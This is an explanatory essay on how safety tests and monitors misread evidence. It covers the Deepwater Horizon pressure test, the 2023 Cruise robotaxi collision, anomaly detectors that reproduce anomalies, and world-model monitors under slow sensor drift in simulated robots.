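If the crew had rejected the test, they would have had to use rig time to clear out the spacer and repeat the test. In *A Signal Detection Model to Interpret Safety Tests in Offshore Oil Drilling* (2018), Tabibzadeh, von Winterfeldt and Meshkati built a model for weighing that lost time against the consequences of accepting a leaking well. They chose this test partly because a federal court found in 2014 that interpreting it correctly would have averted the blowout.

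The model calculates how far the pressure can rise after bleeding before the crew should reject the test. In its base case for a well like Macondo, the preventer has a 1% chance of leaking and the well a 2% chance, and accepting a leaking well costs 2,000 times as much as rejecting a sound one. These assumptions give a limit of 247 psi. Tabibzadeh and colleagues then looked for assumptions that would justify accepting 1,400 psi. When they cut the chance of a leaking well to 1 in 100,000 and the cost ratio to 300, the limit rose only to 837 psi. When they lowered the ratio further, to 250, there was no limit, and the crew could accept any pressure.

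That sudden jump is a reason not to rely on the exact limits. The model also uses only a single pressure reading and leaves out what the crew had already learned, such as that they had sealed the preventer and the riser level had held. But the exercise shows how extreme the crew's assumptions would have had to be, and BP's cement job was risky to begin with.

The base-case figures also show that the bladder effect, even if real, would not have justified accepting the well. At a cost ratio of 2,000, the crew should accept a well only if the chance of a leak is below about 1 in 2,000. Suppose the effect always produced 1,400 psi in a sound well, so that the reading was just as likely with good cement as with bad. The drill pipe test would then have given no information about the cement, so the crew should not have counted it as a pass. The chance of a leak would have stayed at 2%, which is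 40 times too high.

The zero pressure reading on the kill line would then have been the only evidence for good cement. By the same arithmetic, it could justify accepting the well only if fewer than about 1 in 40 leaking wells would produce that reading. That is hard to believe, because the line was narrow and might have been full of material made for plugging cracks.

### Bias, training or time pressure

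The National Commission concluded that the people on the rig apparently began by assuming the cement was good, then kept running tests and proposing explanations until they had convinced themselves it was. Researchers who study control rooms and cockpits use the term "fixation" for when operators settle on a first diagnosis and fit later readings to it. A post on the Pace Environmental Law Review blog goes further and treats the accident as proof that cognitive bias can overcome people's fear for their own lives.

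Much of the evidence suggests the crew didn't understand the danger, contrary to what that reading assumes. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and Transocean did not train its crews to run or interpret it. One independent expert had to look up a procedure in an academic text. A week after the blowout, Kaluza was still calling the results "rock solid", which sounds more like he had misunderstood the test than explained away a warning, although he also had his own conduct to defend.

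Ignorance explains only part of what happened. Kaluza and Vidrine both described a pass in terms of whether the well flowed. By that standard the kill line test passed, but the earlier attempts had failed, because far too much fluid came back and at one point the kill line kept spurting until the crew closed it. They repeated the test after each bad result and stopped after the first good one. Either confirmation bias or deference to an experienced crew would produce that pattern, and the National Commission also saw signs of a desire for consensus.

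Haste alone is a weaker explanation, because the group spent hours on the test and discussion. But they never took the time to clear out the spacer, which would have removed one source of confusion.

Tabibzadeh and colleagues argue that bad management can contribute to bias. In their account, poor training can make people underestimate the chance of a leak, and pressure to save money can make a missed leak seem less serious. They rank personnel management as the most influential organizational factor, followed by poor communication about uncertainty and then economic pressure. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016), which investigates industrial accidents, used the mismatch between the two gauges as a case study in non-technical skills, such as communication and decision-making.

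Psychologists studying confirmation bias in the laboratory can vary one cause at a time, but nobody can do this with an accident, which happens only once. Most plausibly, a lack of training and criteria let people keep believing a false theory, while their belief that the cement was good influenced which gauge they trusted.

### What US rules now require

In April 2010 US regulators did not require this test, but that October they issued an interim rule requiring it on all wells. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012), narrowed the requirement to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed, as at Macondo, or with a mudline suspension system, which supports the well's steel casing at the seabed.

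The regulations in force in July 2026, published in eCFR's *Well Operations and Equipment*, address several of the failures at Macondo. An operator must submit its pressure test procedure and pass criteria to the regulator for approval, and resubmit them if it changes either. It must have two barriers in place before the test, whereas BP was relying on the bottom cement alone. Before replacing heavy mud with a lighter fluid, it must explain how it will monitor the volumes entering and leaving the well.

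In July 2026 the Interior Department merged its two offshore energy bureaus. Democrats and environmentalists think this reverses key reforms made after the disaster, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026).

If pressure builds up or fluid flows during a test, the operator must investigate the cause immediately. If the operator confirms a failure, it must correct the problem, notify the regulator and get approval for the retest. But the operator runs the investigation, so a team that believed in the bladder effect could conclude that nothing had failed and never reach the later steps. The approved criteria offer better protection, because the operator must write them before there is an odd reading to explain. If they require the drill pipe to stay at zero pressure, a reading of 1,400 psi is a failure whatever the crew thinks caused it.

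## The Cruise robotaxi that misread a collision

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian head-on in San Francisco. In less than two seconds, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and chose the response for that type of collision, which was to pull over. The car stopped, then drove another 20 feet to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

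The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports but blacked out parts of Exponent's to protect business information. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the reports' timelines into a safety analysis. He recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, which makes their findings against the software easier to trust.

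### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman started crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Cruise's software had been tracking her for about half a minute and had correctly labeled her a pedestrian. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

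The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, carried her on its hood and roof for more than a second, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi's software began to lose track of her within a second of the Nissan hitting her, and last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. After that, it detected only that something was in the space ahead, and braked for it.

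Exponent thinks a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her, but it calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as she landed, about half a second earlier than it did. The table gives the rest of the sequence, in seconds from when the robotaxi's bumper touched her.

| Time | Event | Response of the car's systems |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Something occupies the space in front of the car | Brakes and steers right |
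| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman | Detects a collision and classifies it as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Anti-lock braking activates |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Starts moving again 0.05 seconds later |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion | Traction control activates |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others | Enters a fault state and begins to stop |
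| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

### How the type of collision determined the response

In the parts of its report that Cruise left visible, Exponent describes a chain of classifications:

1. The software detects a collision when its sensor data exceed a threshold.
2. It classes the object as either a motor vehicle or a vulnerable road user, meaning a person who is not in a vehicle. Large objects count as vehicles, and anything unidentified counts as a person.
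3. It assigns the impact to the front, rear, left or right of the car, using the object's tracked position just before contact.
4. It estimates how likely an injury is and selects a stopping maneuver to match.

A frontal collision with a pedestrian would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was. The software's response to a side collision was milder, and the car pulled over to the outermost lane.

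The car's software misjudged the location of the impact. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light. The sensors detected only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane, and the software's track placed her beside the car. Such a track could come from someone standing beside the car or from someone lying in front of it with a leg sticking out.

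Even a side collision should not have made the car move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop, up to 100 feet away. In its summary of the findings, Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Still, with a correct map the car would presumably have stayed where it was, and this accident would not have revealed that the software could register a collision on the wrong side of the car.

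### Signals that conflicted with a side impact

A quarter of a second before contact, the car braked and swerved because it had detected something in front of it. The collision software then recorded a side impact. The earlier detection was a reason to doubt that classification, though not proof that it was wrong, since a car that swerves may strike an object a glancing blow.

The wheel data provided more evidence against a side impact. Anti-lock braking means little by itself, because hard braking can trigger it without anything under the wheel. The traction control event is harder to explain. From the recorded wheel speeds, Koopman estimates that the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph, while the car never exceeded 7.7 mph. A car pulling away freely after a side impact would be unlikely to spin a wheel like that.

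Exponent doesn't describe how these events could have changed the collision type. Cruise redacted some of the collision software's inputs, so the wheels may have played a part that the public version doesn't show. In any case, the car kept pulling over for two seconds after traction control activated.

A second misreading finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel was on the woman's leg and turning at a different speed from the others. According to a passage of Quinn Emanuel's report quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), a diagnostic attributed the mismatch to a failed wheel speed sensor. The software had discarded a correct reading, just as Hitomi's discarded its star tracker. But while Hitomi's software carried on without the instrument, Cruise's responded to the suspected sensor failure by stopping the car, which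 may have spared the woman another 80 feet of dragging.

### Lost perception or misinterpretation

Much of this failure came from gaps in what the car detected. If the lidar had covered the area around the bumper, the software would probably have placed the woman in front of the car and kept it still. The day after the collision, Cruise's engineering and safety teams discussed a rapid fix to help the cars detect people close by or underneath. Her legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. It can't have explained the legs away, because it never treated them as an object that needed explaining.

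A 2025 accident shows that a robotaxi can make this kind of error just by losing track of a person, without misclassifying a collision. An electric scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped robotaxi belonging to Zoox, another driverless taxi company, and fell beside it. The car then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles because a stopped car could lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off.

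Poor perception does not fully explain why the Cruise car moved. Koopman points out that the software had tracked a pedestrian up to the moment another car hit her a few feet away, and then behaved as if she were no longer there. Losing track of someone that close is evidence that she is somewhere the sensors can't see, such as low down against the bumper. The software could have inferred this without a better view if it had kept a record of her and connected it with the impact that followed.

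The software also had enough information to treat the impact as serious. Exponent concluded that losing the "pedestrian" label had no effect on the response, because the software treated unidentified objects as people. It was therefore already treating the collision as one with a person, but it moved the car without establishing where that person was. Exponent adds that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

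The software detected the impact but classified it as a milder type of collision than it was. Poor perception made the milder type fit the data.

### No category for "can't tell"

Cruise's designers had planned for uncertainty about what the car hit, and their default was cautious. But Exponent lists only the car's four sides as possible impact locations. Any first contact must be on one of those sides, but the list has no entry for a person under the car or for an impact that the sensors could not locate. Software that must pick from a fixed list will always find a best match, even when no entry fits the observation well. It could test for a poor match and decline to choose, but the visible parts of Exponent's report mention no such test.

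An "unknown" category would have helped only if it made the car stay still. Staying still can be right even when a side impact is the most likely explanation. Suppose driving off with a person underneath is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a minute. The car should then wait unless the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. If the software were 95% sure of a side impact, and one in ten of the remaining cases left a person under the car, the chance would be 1 in 200, five times that threshold. Choosing the most probable category and acting as if it were certain ignores that risk.

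Waiting has drawbacks too, because a stopped car blocks traffic and emergency vehicles, and another driver may run into it. Cruise designed the pullover to get its cars away from moving traffic, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced such choices. But collisions with pedestrians are rare. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's summary of its Cruise investigation, counts five of them, three with injuries, among 2,759 reports the agency examined. Waiting after each of those five would have caused very little obstruction. A cautious rule would also hold cars in place after they bumped into something harmless that the software could not identify, and it is unknown how often that happened.

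Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. In this case the wait could have been short, because Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them saw the woman on the hood and heard the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operator to check. But people can misjudge a collision too. Cruise's incident team first rated this one as minor, based on information from the remote center, and did not raise the rating until two hours after the crash.

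### The recall

On October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the accident an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer kept the fleet running. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise paused all driverless operations two days later.

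Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated November 2, covers the collision software on 950 vehicles. After hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, a car could pull over when it should stay still. From past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between one such collision every two years and almost five a year. Other drivers will keep creating the conditions for these collisions. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo robotaxi, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

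Cruise issued a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary on October 2, but the recall report does not explain how. The update may have located impacts more accurately, added a category for uncertain ones, or kept the car still after more types of collision. Any of these changes could have kept the car stationary in a replay of the October 2 accident, but only the last two would protect someone whose position the sensors got wrong in a new way. Cruise has since shut down, so its driverless cars will not drive enough miles to show how well the update worked.

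## Anomaly detectors that reproduce the anomalies they should catch

Cruise's designers wrote their list of collision types by hand, but nobody can list every way that a factory line, a water network or a cluster of servers might go wrong, and records of past failures are scarce. Engineers therefore often train a neural network on records of normal operation and have it flag whatever does not fit. The network serves as the monitor's world model.

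Two common scores measure how badly a new record fits. One is the reconstruction error, the difference between the record and the network's copy of it. The other is how improbable the record is under the network's estimate of what normal records look like. Either score can be low for a plainly wrong record, because the network may copy it accurately or rate it as likely.

An obvious cause is training data that contains anomalies, as with the thief who copied files every night of the year the detector learned from. But networks can also learn to reproduce anomalies when every training record was normal.

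### An overheated tank with zero error

The reconstruction method usually uses an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses each record into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the record from that code. Training adjusts both to rebuild normal records as accurately as possible. The code has room only for the main ways normal records vary, so designers expect anything unusual to be lost and show up as reconstruction error.

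Suppose a tank has two thermometers. Let x be the difference between their average reading and the tank's usual temperature, and y the disagreement between them. In normal operation x ranges from −10 to 10 degrees and y stays within 1 degree of zero. An autoencoder whose code holds a single number does best by keeping x, which varies most, and dropping y. It rebuilds (x, y) as (x, 0), so its error, the mean of the squared differences, is

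((x − x)² + (y − 0)²) / 2 = y² / 2

With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector behaves as follows.

| Reading (x, y) | Rebuilt as | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0.5), an ordinary reading | (8, 0) | 0.125 | No |
| (0, 3), a mild disagreement | (0, 0) | 4.5 | Yes |
| (100, 0), a tank 100 degrees too hot | (100, 0) | 0 | No |

The overheated tank gets a better score than the ordinary reading because the network has learned that the two thermometers agree, and they still agree when the tank is 100 degrees too hot.

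Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, proved that every fully trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. Such a network projects each record onto a flat surface that runs along the directions in which normal data vary most. If the columns of a matrix V hold those directions, the network rebuilds a record a as aVVᵀ. Any record on the surface can be written as a = cVᵀ for some code c. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

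aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero however large c is, so some records at any distance from the training data come back perfect.

Most practical networks are nonlinear, but many behave linearly far from their training data. Their most common unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. Outside the training data, units may stop switching on or off, so the network computes a single linear function. When Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU networks on two-dimensional data, they found areas well outside the data where the reconstruction error was lower than in much of the normal region. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, handled extreme values better. But when the normal data formed two clusters, those networks had a band of low error between the clusters.

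### The identity shortcut

A network with enough capacity can copy its input without learning anything about normal data. Researchers call this the identity shortcut. *BoRAD* (Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) gives the simplest case, a layer that multiplies each input by 1 and adds 0. This layer reproduces both normal and scratched images perfectly.

Ordinary training does not discourage a detector from reproducing anomalies. Bauer (2026) states in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* that a good detector's network should return a record unchanged if and only if the record is normal. Training on normal records teaches the network to return those unchanged, but leaves to chance whether it alters anomalous ones.

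A network is more likely to copy its input when the data is more varied. A factory may want one network for all its products, and copying is an easy way to handle them all. Designers can make copying harder by shortening the code, but Hoang and colleagues point out that if the code is too short, the network confuses the categories. It then rebuilds a normal item of one kind with the appearance of another, which raises a false alarm.

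Even an autoencoder with a short code can reproduce anomalies well. Bouman and Heskes trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s with a code of two numbers, far too few to copy arbitrary images. They searched the possible codes for images that the network would reproduce well. One such image resembled no digit, yet its error was 0.014, while the best-reproduced normal image had an error of 8.47. A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, reproduced a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal images.

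Bouman and Heskes built these images by searching for failures, so the experiment does not show how often a real fault would look like one. The two-number code was also so small that the networks reproduced normal images poorly, which made the contrast larger. Whether the failures appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting point, and some came and went from one round of training to the next. They are hard to find because a team with only normal data has no anomalies to test each network on. Bouman and Heskes recommend running the same kind of search on any trained autoencoder before relying on it.

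Low error on an unfamiliar image can also be correct. The same search found a region of low error near the edge of the 1s, where there were few training images. Images in this region were 1s written at an unusual slant, which a good detector should accept. The network had generalized sensibly there, but the error alone could not distinguish this case from the blend of a 0 and a 1.

Checking the code as well as the error would catch the overheated tank, because its code of 100 is far outside the normal range of −10 to 10. But Bouman and Heskes caution that distances between codes are not always reliable, because an anomaly's code can be close to the codes of normal data.

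### Unfamiliar images that seem more probable

Scoring records by their probability can also miss anomalies, though it looks safer because a model that spreads its probability over normal records should have little left for anything else. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case among image models of the time. A model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its own training data. The likelihood is the probability, or strictly the probability density, that the model assigns to an image, so a detector that flags low likelihoods would rate the house numbers as less anomalous than the training images.

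*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) found the same failure in another model, PixelCNN. The model's surprise averaged 3.12 bits per color value of each pixel for familiar images, from CIFAR-10, but only 2.13 bits for unfamiliar images of house numbers. An alarm triggered by high surprise would have rated the house numbers as more normal than the familiar images. The failure did not extend to every unfamiliar dataset, since photographs of faces averaged 3.33 bits, more than the familiar images.

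Part of the explanation may be that in many dimensions, the point with the highest probability density is very different from a typical one. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the center, where every coordinate is 0. But each squared coordinate of a sample averages 1, so the squared distance from the center averages 3,072, and the distance is about √3,072, or 55. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the center. The density at the center is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a distance of 55, but the region around the center is so small that samples practically never land there.

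If the center of the model's distribution represents a plain gray image, that image has the highest likelihood, but the model's samples look like random speckle. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that real image models behave similarly. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave an all-black image the highest likelihood of any image the researchers tried, but nobody saw the model generate one.

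Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, suggest that simplicity alone can produce the effect. The average surprise of a dataset is the sum of two terms:

average surprise = entropy of the dataset + mismatch between the dataset and the model

Entropy measures how varied a dataset is, and equals the average surprise of its data under a perfect model of that dataset. Suppose the training photographs have an entropy of 9,000 bits and the model fits them perfectly, so their average surprise is 9,000 bits. If house numbers have an entropy of 4,000 bits and the model's mismatch with them adds 3,000, their average surprise is 7,000 bits, which is still lower than that of the photographs.

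Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also report an objection to blaming entropy alone. If house numbers could never occur among the training photographs, a perfect model would give them zero probability, and the mismatch would be infinite. The measured surprise is far from infinite, so a poor fit probably explains some of the failure.

To find out why the models predicted house numbers so well, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model that predicted each pixel only from neighbors up to three pixels away. It could represent smooth surfaces and edges but not a whole frog or truck. It matched the full model on house numbers, at 2.13 bits per value, and did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, at 3.25 bits against 3.12. Nearly all of the full model's performance therefore came from local patterns that most photographs share.

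They proposed scoring each image by how much better the full model does than the local one. By their figures, the full model saves about 400 bits on an average CIFAR-10 image, 60 on a face and none on a house number, so the familiar CIFAR-10 images score highest. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that the average number of bits each model needs includes the entropy of the incoming data, which cancels when one model's average is subtracted from the other's. Scores for individual familiar and unfamiliar images can still overlap, and the method needs a second model that captures what the two kinds of data have in common.

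### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues instead proposed flagging data that are either too surprising or not surprising enough. Box's predictive check would pass the house numbers because it flags only improbable results. The typicality test averages the surprise of a batch of images and raises an alarm if the result is above or below the training data's average by more than a set limit. The designers set the limit by drawing many batches from normal images kept out of training and choosing a value that about 99% of those batches stay within.

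The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged.

| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The false alarm rate was 1% for both Glow models and 3% to 5% for PixelCNN, so the test flagged letters less often than clothing. The two sets happened to produce almost the same spread of likelihoods, and a test that uses only the likelihood cannot separate them at any batch size. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar overlap when they trained Glow on faces and tested it on CIFAR-10.

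The need for batches seriously limits a monitor. Single images vary so widely in surprise that a shift is visible only in the average, which means a monitor that must judge one event at a time gets little help. Even in a batch, if only one record in ten comes from an intruder, the average moves a tenth as far as it would if they all did.

### Whether a stronger model detects less

If a detector misses anomalies because its model reproduces or predicts too much, improving the model might make detection worse. *GT-PSSM* (Koo, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports that, for reconstruction methods, a closer fit to normal training data was associated with poorer detection.

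Ispak, Tileylioglu and Akagunduz (2026), in *Variational Autoencoders for P-wave Detection on Strong Motion Earthquake Spectrograms*, found some evidence that anomaly detectors can reproduce the anomalies they should catch. To detect P-waves, the first waves to arrive from an earthquake, they trained 492 autoencoders on recordings of them, treating P-waves as normal and background noise as the anomaly. Networks with skip connections, which carry detail from the encoder to the decoder without passing it through the code, had the lowest reconstruction error but also reproduced noise well. Networks with attention layers, which relate distant parts of a recording to one another, detected P-waves best. Their AUC was 0.875, meaning that they ranked a random P-wave above a random stretch of noise 87.5% of the time.

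Ispak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reconstruction and detection, but lower reconstruction error did not always mean poorer detection. The networks with skip connections did better on both measures than the plain networks, which had neither addition and were the worst at detection.

Contrary to the earlier reports, Koo and colleagues found that as their detector fitted normal data better, it generally also got better at detecting anomalies. They built the detector for streams of sensor readings and measured both every five rounds of training. The result held on all four datasets they tested, two from water plants under cyberattack and two from company servers.

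The difference probably comes from how each network can improve its fit. Koo and colleagues' model rebuilds each reading from a summary of earlier readings and a code for the current one. The current reading can reach the output only through that code, and training penalizes the code for carrying information that the past did not predict. Copying therefore incurs a penalty, and the model improves its fit mainly by learning how the system behaves. Ispak and colleagues' training has a similar penalty, but skip connections carry detail around the code, where the penalty does not apply.

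A detector that learns more about the system can also catch anomalies that a weaker model would miss. Two measurements on eBay's servers normally moved together, but during one long anomaly they drifted apart while one of them stayed within its usual range. The model had learned the relationship, so its anomaly score rose.

Zhang and colleagues' image models fit this account too. Letting their local model use neighbors two pixels away instead of one improved it on both clothing and unfamiliar handwritten characters. Extending the range from two pixels to five improved it further on clothing, from 2.93 to 2.88 bits per value, but made it slightly worse on two sets of unfamiliar characters. The early gains came from patterns that all the images shared. Only the later gains, which were small and came from patterns specific to clothing, helped to tell the datasets apart.

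A better model can also prevent false alarms by predicting when readings will be noisy. When water flow rises abruptly, readings fluctuate, and a detector that scores them by squared error flags the fluctuations as faults. Koo and colleagues' model predicts both a value and a spread for each reading, so a large deviation counts for less when the predicted spread is wide. This raised the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.71 to 0.73 on one water plant and by smaller amounts elsewhere. The same tolerance could hide an attack timed to coincide with a surge in flow.

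That F1 score of 0.73 still leaves many errors. The test covers two days in ten-second steps, and attacks take up about 6% of those steps, or just under three hours. If the detector misses as many steps as it wrongly flags, each kind of error adds up to about 46 minutes. Koo and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best score on the test data, which an operator could not do in advance.

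Comparisons between detectors also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Many earlier studies credit a detector with catching a whole anomaly if it flags a single moment of it. In Koo and colleagues' tests, a system called Anomaly Transformer scored 0.998 on one server under that rule and 0.026 without it.

None of this shows that larger models detect anomalies better in general. When Koo and colleagues varied the sizes of the code and the summary on one of the water plants, detection changed little. But their training results show that a network can fit its data more closely without getting worse at detection when it has no easy way to copy its input.

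### Making copying fail

Several remedies change the task so that copying no longer works:

- **Masking** hides part of a normal image and trains the network to fill it in from the surroundings. RIAD is one such system.
- **Synthetic anomalies** are normal images that the designers damage on purpose. CutPaste moves a piece of an image to another place in it, and DRAEM pastes in foreign textures. Bauer also uses foreign textures, blended in at varying opacity, and trains the network to restore the original.
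- **A memory of normal examples** limits what the detector can treat as familiar. PatchCore stores features of normal image patches and measures how far each new patch is from the nearest stored one.

Bauer compares these systems on two collections of product photographs, MVTec AD and VisA. The figures are AUCs in percent, so 50 is guessing.

| Method | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 63.0 | 54.9 |
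| Masking (RIAD) | 91.7 | 81.1 |
| Synthetic anomalies (CutPaste) | 95.2 | 85.1 |
| Synthetic anomalies (DRAEM) | 98.0 | 88.7 |
| Memory (PatchCore) | 99.2 | 94.7 |
| Synthetic anomalies (Bauer) | 99.9 | 98.5 |

Many of the scores come from separate publications with slightly different conditions, and the systems differ in more than their remedy, so the gaps between the top scores mean little. The gap between those scores and the plain autoencoder's is too large to dismiss. Bauer's network is a modified U-Net, a design known for its skip connections, which make it easy to copy the input. Evidently, a network can have such a route and still detect anomalies well if its training penalizes copying damage.

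Hoang and colleagues isolated the effect of masking within a single system and found it was much smaller. Removing masking lowered the AUC on MVTec AD from 99.08% to 98.84%. Without any of their additions, the system already scored 98.16%, because it compared features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. Masking may matter most for networks that have little else to stop them from copying their input.

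Bouman and Heskes note that adding a memory module to an autoencoder helps limit its reproduction of distant anomalies but makes it much worse at reproducing anything, including normal records. A benchmark can hide this drawback. The detector will raise more false alarms unless its designers raise the threshold, which lets mild anomalies through again.

Training on synthetic damage works only if the network can also repair real faults. Bauer argues that it can repair scratches, dents and other flaws that clash with their surroundings, because it learns to use the surroundings to restore the damaged area, whatever the damage looks like. This skill does not carry over to what he calls logical anomalies, where every part looks normal and only the combination is wrong. For example, the network might reproduce an image of a box containing two left shoes without changing either shoe.

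When data arrive over time, a detector can predict the next values instead of copying the current ones. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems*, adapted a small language model, GPT-2, to monitor cloud software. They argue that large models are especially prone to the identity shortcut because of their high capacity. Their system predicts the next second's measurements, log entries and service calls from earlier ones, so it cannot copy a value it has not yet received. Its F1 scores were 3.1%, 1.4% and 0.9% higher than the previous best on three datasets. The rival system differed in other ways too, so prediction may explain only part of the improvement.

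Tang and colleagues' system raises an alarm if any of the three data streams looks abnormal. This catches faults that show up in only one stream, but it also raises the overall false alarm rate. If each stream has a 1% false alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is about 3%.

A detector that predicts the next value can still copy its input in a weaker way, by forecasting that the next value will equal the last one. If a server's load jumps from 40% to 95% and stays there, this forecast is wrong by 55 points at the jump and correct at every reading afterward. The detector can therefore raise the alarm only at the jump, and it can't raise one at all if the load climbs so gradually that no single step looks unusual.

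## A robot's world model under slow sensor drift

Sensors often go wrong gradually, as when a camera lens fogs over, so no single reading looks unusual. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how fast the readings of simulated robots had to drift before a monitor built on a world model raised an alarm. Such monitors already worked for sudden changes. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used a world model to predict the flight of a small drone, and the prediction error jumped when they hit the drone with a broomstick.

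### Four robots and three detectors

The robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs, Ant has four and Hopper has one. A control program had already learned by trial and error to move each robot. Hong then trained a neural network as the world model, which predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the robot's action. The prediction error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual readings.

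Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The readings were correct for the first 300, which gave the detectors a baseline of normal prediction error. After that, Hong added an offset to the velocity readings and increased it by a fixed amount at every step. Hong tested 16 drift speeds, from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step, with 80 runs for each combination of robot, detector and speed.

Hong ran three kinds of detector on the prediction error:

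- An averaging detector smooths the error and raises an alarm if it stays a set number of standard deviations above the baseline for a set number of steps.
- A variance detector raises an alarm if the errors of the last 50 steps vary much more than they did in the baseline.
- A percentile detector does no smoothing and compares individual errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline.

### A sharp threshold

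As drift speed increased, the share of runs with an alarm rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of speeds. The table gives this threshold speed for the averaging detector, from its most sensitive setting to its strictest.

| Robot | Normal prediction error | Threshold, drift per step | Total drift after 700 steps at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.2 to 2.8 |
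| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.2 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 | Usually falls first |

Hopper had the most accurate world model and the highest threshold, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to the threshold. According to Hong's fitted curves, doubling the required number of standard deviations raises the threshold by about 35% on HalfCheetah and 155% on Ant, whose normal errors include more extreme values. An engineer would therefore have to measure the threshold on each machine.

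Some of the low thresholds came with many false alarms. On Walker2d, detectors raised an alarm in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. At a drift of 0.003 per step, they did no better than chance. On HalfCheetah and Ant, most detectors caught that drift with few false alarms.

The choice of baseline may be part of the problem, because prediction errors can rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, found that eight of fifteen detectors gave systematically different scores to the early and late parts of fault-free runs. Hong's detectors compare everything after step 300 with the steps before it. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each step with the same step in fault-free runs, and their own detector responded about 16 steps sooner as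 a result. This comparison works only for tasks that follow a regular schedule.

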